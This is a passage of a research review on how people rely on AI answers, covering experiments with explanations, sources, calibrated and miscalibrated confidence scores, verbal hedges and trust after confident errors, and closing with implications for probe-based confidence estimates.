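Questionnaires measure trust but not reliance. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and accepted more faulty responses, but their scores on a general trust scale did not change. A survey using only this scale would have missed the effect. People's reports of their own habits are also unreliable. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when working with AI, but participants opened a source for fewer than half of the responses.

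People's choices to accept or reject a model's answers measure how much they rely on it. Researchers know which answers are right, so they can count mistaken acceptances and mistaken rejections separately. But the conditions are artificial. In the experiments on explanations, sources and clarifying questions, between half and two-thirds of the responses were wrong, and participants had little at stake. A user whose chatbot is usually right may check less than these participants did, but could also lose less by not checking.

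Conversation records come from real tasks but don't show whether the answers were correct. When a user carries on without comment, they may have believed the answer, checked it elsewhere or stopped caring. The 28.7% figure therefore doesn't show whether users challenge wrong answers more often than correct ones. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the answers and compare the two rates.

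### Which cues go with reliability

The table gives a rough comparison of the cues in the experiments with choices. It shows how much each cue changed acceptance, in percentage points, compared with the same kind of answer without the cue. A useful cue raises acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

| Cue | Study | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues | +11 | +5 |
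| Sources | Kim and colleagues | +6 | −10 |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | Palod and colleagues | +14 | +4 |
| Full reasoning trace | Palod and colleagues | +15 | 0 |
| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | +7 | −7 |
| Clarifying questions | Zheng and colleagues | +15 | +13 |

Explanations seem to have worked better in both studies than their reputation suggests. They raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, although the difference could be due to chance. If the changes that Kim and colleagues measured held for other models, and accepting a wrong answer were as harmful as rejecting a right one, explanations would improve people's decisions overall for any model that is right more than about 30% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer were nine times as harmful, the model would have to be right about 79% of the time. An explanation that helps someone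 answer trivia questions could therefore harm someone deciding on a medical dose.

Length and clarifying questions are the weakest guides to accuracy. People respond strongly to both, but a model can write a longer explanation or ask a question just as easily when its answer is going to be wrong. Tone is no better a guide unless something ties it to the model's confidence, as the matched wording did.

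A cue seems to indicate reliability when it is harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. For example, it is hard to find an accurate source that supports a false claim, or to write out a faulty plan without including a step that fails. But these cues only help people who check them, and most participants never opened a source. Trust is therefore most likely to follow reliability when checking is easy or mistakes soon become obvious. Otherwise, people tend to trust answers that are long, confident and easy to follow, which wrong answers can also be.

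## Whether showing confidence improves people's decisions

A program can compare a confidence score with a threshold every time, but a person has to notice the score, work out what it means and act on it. They also need something better to fall back on when the score is low, such as their own knowledge or a web search. If any of these is missing, even a good score may not improve their decisions.

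### What a score could add

Suppose a person gets 70% of a set of questions right without help. A model answers the same questions, with a confidence of 0.9 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half. Its confidence scores are calibrated, so it is also right 70% of the time. Assume for now that the person does equally well on both halves.

| What the person does | Accuracy where the score is 0.9 | Accuracy where the score is 0.5 | Joint accuracy |
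|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps their own answers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts every answer from the model | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Ignores the score and accepts half at random | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Follows the score | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Following the score means accepting the model's answer when its confidence is above 0.7, the person's own chance of being right.

A base-rate score would be 0.7 on every answer, so 70% of the answers the person accepted would be correct, whatever share they accepted. If the model were right 80% of the time, the base rate would be enough reason to accept every answer, but the person would need to learn it only once.

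Suppose the model is overconfident and shows 0.95 and 0.75 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The order of the answers is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.74. Someone who believes the numbers accepts every answer and gets 70% right, while someone who has learned that "0.75" means an even chance still gets 80% right.

The gain also depends on where the person makes mistakes. If they get 90% of the first half right and 50% of the second, following the score gives 70% accuracy, the same as ignoring it.

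### When people and models fail on the same questions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 participants to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, given eight facts about each person from US census data, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions, earning 5 cents for each correct one and losing 2 cents for each mistake. On each case they made their own prediction first, then chose between it and a model's. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

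Participants who saw the scores chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores had the same effect when participants had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the model's prediction. People understood the scores and adjusted their reliance, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

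The participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model was more accurate at every level of confidence, though by less when its confidence was low. A participant who rejected a doubtful prediction therefore usually replaced it with one that was less likely to be right. When the model's confidence was high, the two seldom disagreed, so switching answers could gain little. The average participant would have done best by accepting every prediction, and a confidence score can't improve on that policy for someone who is no more accurate than the model at any level of confidence.

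Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the model. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without it (83% versus 84%).

### How much discrimination helps

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive a formula for the best joint accuracy a person can reach with a model's advice. Let h be the person's accuracy, a the model's accuracy, and d the distance between the model's average scores for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The scores follow bell curves of equal width once converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Then

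joint accuracy = h·[a·Φ(r) + (1 − a)·Φ(r + d)] + a·[1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / d − d/2

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Φ(r) is the share of the model's right answers that the person rejects, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that they reject. The first part of the formula is therefore the person's success on the advice they reject, and the second part is the right advice they accept. AUROC equals Φ(d/√2).

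The formula doesn't include calibration because it assumes the person already knows how often the model is right at each score. For that person, only the model's accuracy and discrimination matter.

The researchers tested the idea with 110 people. In each of 100 trials, participants watched moving dots for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the right one. The last column below shows the formula applied to each group's accuracy before advice.

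| AI accuracy | AI AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Best possible by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Although the first four AIs were equally accurate, participants' final accuracy rose with the AI's AUROC, and people came within four points of the best possible result. The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the participants, but it helped them more than the three more accurate AIs with lower AUROCs did.

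This is the clearest evidence that discrimination helps people, but the conditions were favourable. Few confidence scores for language models come near an AUROC of 0.99, and the more realistic step from 0.76 to 0.89 added only four points. Participants also got feedback on every trial, so they could learn how reliable the scores were. The experiment didn't vary calibration separately, so it can't show whether calibration or discrimination matters more.

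Confidence scores from real models often don't separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the scores that helped here. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that in some datasets a model's confidence was calibrated on average but had nearly the same distribution for right and wrong answers. The paper suggests that better calibration methods would help people and AI do better together than either does alone, but recalibration can't separate answers that have the same score.

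*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, of which 53% were right. Temperature scaling lowered the model's average confidence from 0.97 to 0.53 and its ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. AUROC was 0.644 before and 0.623 after. The recalibrated Brier score was 0.271, still worse than the 0.249 from always reporting 0.53. The new confidence scores would mislead a user much less but would still be little help in deciding which answers to reject.

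### Scores that are too high or too low

People who get no feedback have to take a confidence score at face value. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much harm a misleading score does in that situation. Its 126 participants named the city shown in photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. A simulated AI that was right 70% of the time then gave its answer and its confidence, which averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. Participants judged ten practice photographs and then 30 that counted, and got no feedback on any of them.

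In a second experiment, another 126 people were told whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, and received feedback during the ten practice photographs.

| | Confidence too low | Confidence matches accuracy | Confidence too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted, no warning | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Advice adopted, with warning | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, no warning | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
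| Gain in accuracy, with warning | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Noticed the mismatch, no warning | 29% | n/a | 26% |
| Noticed the mismatch, with warning | 76% | n/a | 74% |

An average error of ten percentage points in the confidence scores, in either direction, removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. Most people didn't notice the error, and they trusted the AI about as much as participants who saw accurate scores did.

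After the warning, about three-quarters of people recognised the problem, but their decisions were no better. People with the overconfident AI adopted much less of its advice, both good and bad, when they could have subtracted ten points from each score. They also trusted its answers less, although the answers were just as accurate as before. This is a strong argument for developers to correct the score before anyone sees it.

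### Hedges in words

Chatbots express doubt more often in words than in numbers, so readers have to convert the words into a probability. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
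| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the difference between "not sure" and the rest is much too large to be. People treated an admission of doubt as a reason to discard the answer. A model with a 50% chance of being right might reasonably say it isn't sure, but its answer would still be twice as likely to be right as a blind guess among four options.

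Whether a hedge presents the doubt as the system's own also matters. In a September 2023 experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could search the web, and most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

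| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, some with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, some with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the effects of impersonal hedges were too small to distinguish from chance. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful in general.

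Even so, they did no better than people who had no AI. The AI was right only half the time on these questions, so participants lost little by ignoring it, and they could search the web instead. Of those without AI answers, 93% said they had searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges. When the AI was wrong, the group without AI answers was right 65% of the time and the group that saw no hedges was right 33% of the time. The AI's answers had mostly replaced web searches, which were a better source of information, and the hedges only partly reversed this.

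The hedges in this experiment didn't closely match whether the answers were right, so hedges that did might help more. But first-person hedges, unlike impersonal ones, lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company may therefore be tempted to use impersonal hedges, even though they help its users less.

### Trust after confident errors

A model with a good calibration score will still be confidently wrong sometimes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game with 60 questions to study how such errors affect users' trust. For each question, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so participants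 couldn't know the answers or look them up.

The AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96. The paper calls these scores calibrated, though every answer with confidence above 55% was right. Participants still learned to interpret the scores. They judged 89% of answers correctly, compared with about 91% for the best possible strategy.

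Other participants had ten questions like these, then five wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more ordinary questions. After the errors they bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged 78% of answers correctly. Their earnings per question fell from 5.2 to 4.0 cents. Five right answers with very low confidence reduced bets less but lowered earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents.

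In a second experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Earned afterwards | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, later questions | Judged correctly, up to question 40 | Judged correctly, later questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
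| 5 | 158 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, people eventually judged the answers nearly as well as if the errors hadn't happened, but their bets didn't recover. Someone who is right 90% of the time should bet the full 10 cents, so betting less lost them money. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so this shows that recovery is slow within one session, but not whether it is slow over weeks of use.

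Mistrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Overconfidence on one kind of question may therefore reduce the benefit of good confidence scores on others.

These results complicate the finding, which Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute to Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), that deliberately uncalibrated scores can improve joint decisions. An exaggerated score may push people to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored. But the 2022 experiment didn't follow people over time, so it couldn't measure the trust they might lose after exaggerated scores turned out to be wrong.

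### When trust and behaviour come apart

In these experiments, lower trust usually went with lower reliance, but it doesn't have to. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims. It shows which claims have support in a set of research papers, which have none, and what the answer leaves out. The interface gives no confidence score but has a similar purpose.

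Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two texts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about papers on Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one text and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other. They trusted the language model significantly less with PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 out of 7) than with citations (4.22), but their reliance on it did not measurably change (0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations).

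The study measured reliance by how much of the original wording survived, from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for no edits. This doesn't distinguish good reliance from bad. Someone who finds and deletes the one false claim in a text changes very little of it, so they appear more reliant than someone who rewrites accurate sentences. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

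Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants had about 20 minutes per text, and learning a complicated interface may have left them less time for editing. They rated PaperTrail as harder to use than the version with citations. PaperTrail may also have raised trust among some participants and lowered it among others. The first explanation seems the most plausible, because participants could doubt a claim quickly but had to go back to the papers to replace it.

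Zheng and colleagues found the reverse with clarifying questions, which raised acceptance of faulty answers but left general trust unchanged. They also ran a small pilot study that suggests why people who could check an answer often miss its mistakes. Of 21 participants, six identified a response that broke a stated requirement, and only one identified a factual error that contradicted the supporting sources.

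People can also know that advice is good and still not take it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI did about as well on these questions as before, they would have done far better by accepting all its answers. Each extra point on the scale of confidence in their first answer lowered their odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. A calibrated score for the AI can't solve this problem alone, because people have to compare it with their own chance of being right, which they may overestimate.

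### Learning from scores

Confidence scores might also teach people to make better probability estimates of their own. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 beginners, who estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback, practised with the output of a 94%-accurate image classifier, and then judged 120 new images on their own.

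One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. A second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were usually close to 0 or 1. A third saw only the classifier's verdicts. Calibration improved only in the first group, where the calibration part of the Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041 (lower is better). Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, and there was no clear difference in discrimination.

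All three groups began with estimates that were too extreme, and the cautious display made the first group's estimates less extreme. Near-certainty is appropriate for a model that is right 94% of the time, but a beginner who is right 70% of the time shouldn't copy it. The experiment tested people only after they had stopped using the AI, so it isn't evidence that a miscalibrated score helps during use.

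### What this implies for estimates from activations

None of these experiments showed people a confidence estimate derived from a language model's activations. ACUTE's reported experiments measure decision scores, not people's trust. The existing results should still apply in part, because people who don't know how a score was produced should respond to the same score in the same way whether it came from a probe or another method.

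A better confidence score would probably improve decisions moderately. Suppose a person and a model are each right 70% of the time, and the person's accuracy is the same whatever the model's score. By Li and Steyvers' formula, raising the score's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.85 would raise the best possible joint accuracy from about 78% to 81%. Real users would probably gain less, especially without feedback.

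The usefulness of a confidence score also depends on what the user knows, because probes mainly recognise questions that a model tends to get wrong. If the user finds the same questions hard, they will mostly be warned when they lack the knowledge to do better themselves, as happened with the people predicting incomes. A specialist asking about their own field, or anyone with a reliable source to consult, could gain much more from the same warning.

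A probe's calibration can also fail on an unfamiliar subject, and most users in the city experiment didn't notice an average error of ten points. A developer who shows such scores would therefore need to keep checking them against known answers.

Researchers could test the benefit by showing several groups the same answers with different scores: a probe's estimate, recalibrated token probabilities, the base rate, or no score. If the probe group made more correct decisions than the token-probability group, the extra information in the activations would have helped users decide. Comparing the base-rate group with the no-score group would show how much of any improvement came from learning how accurate the model is overall.
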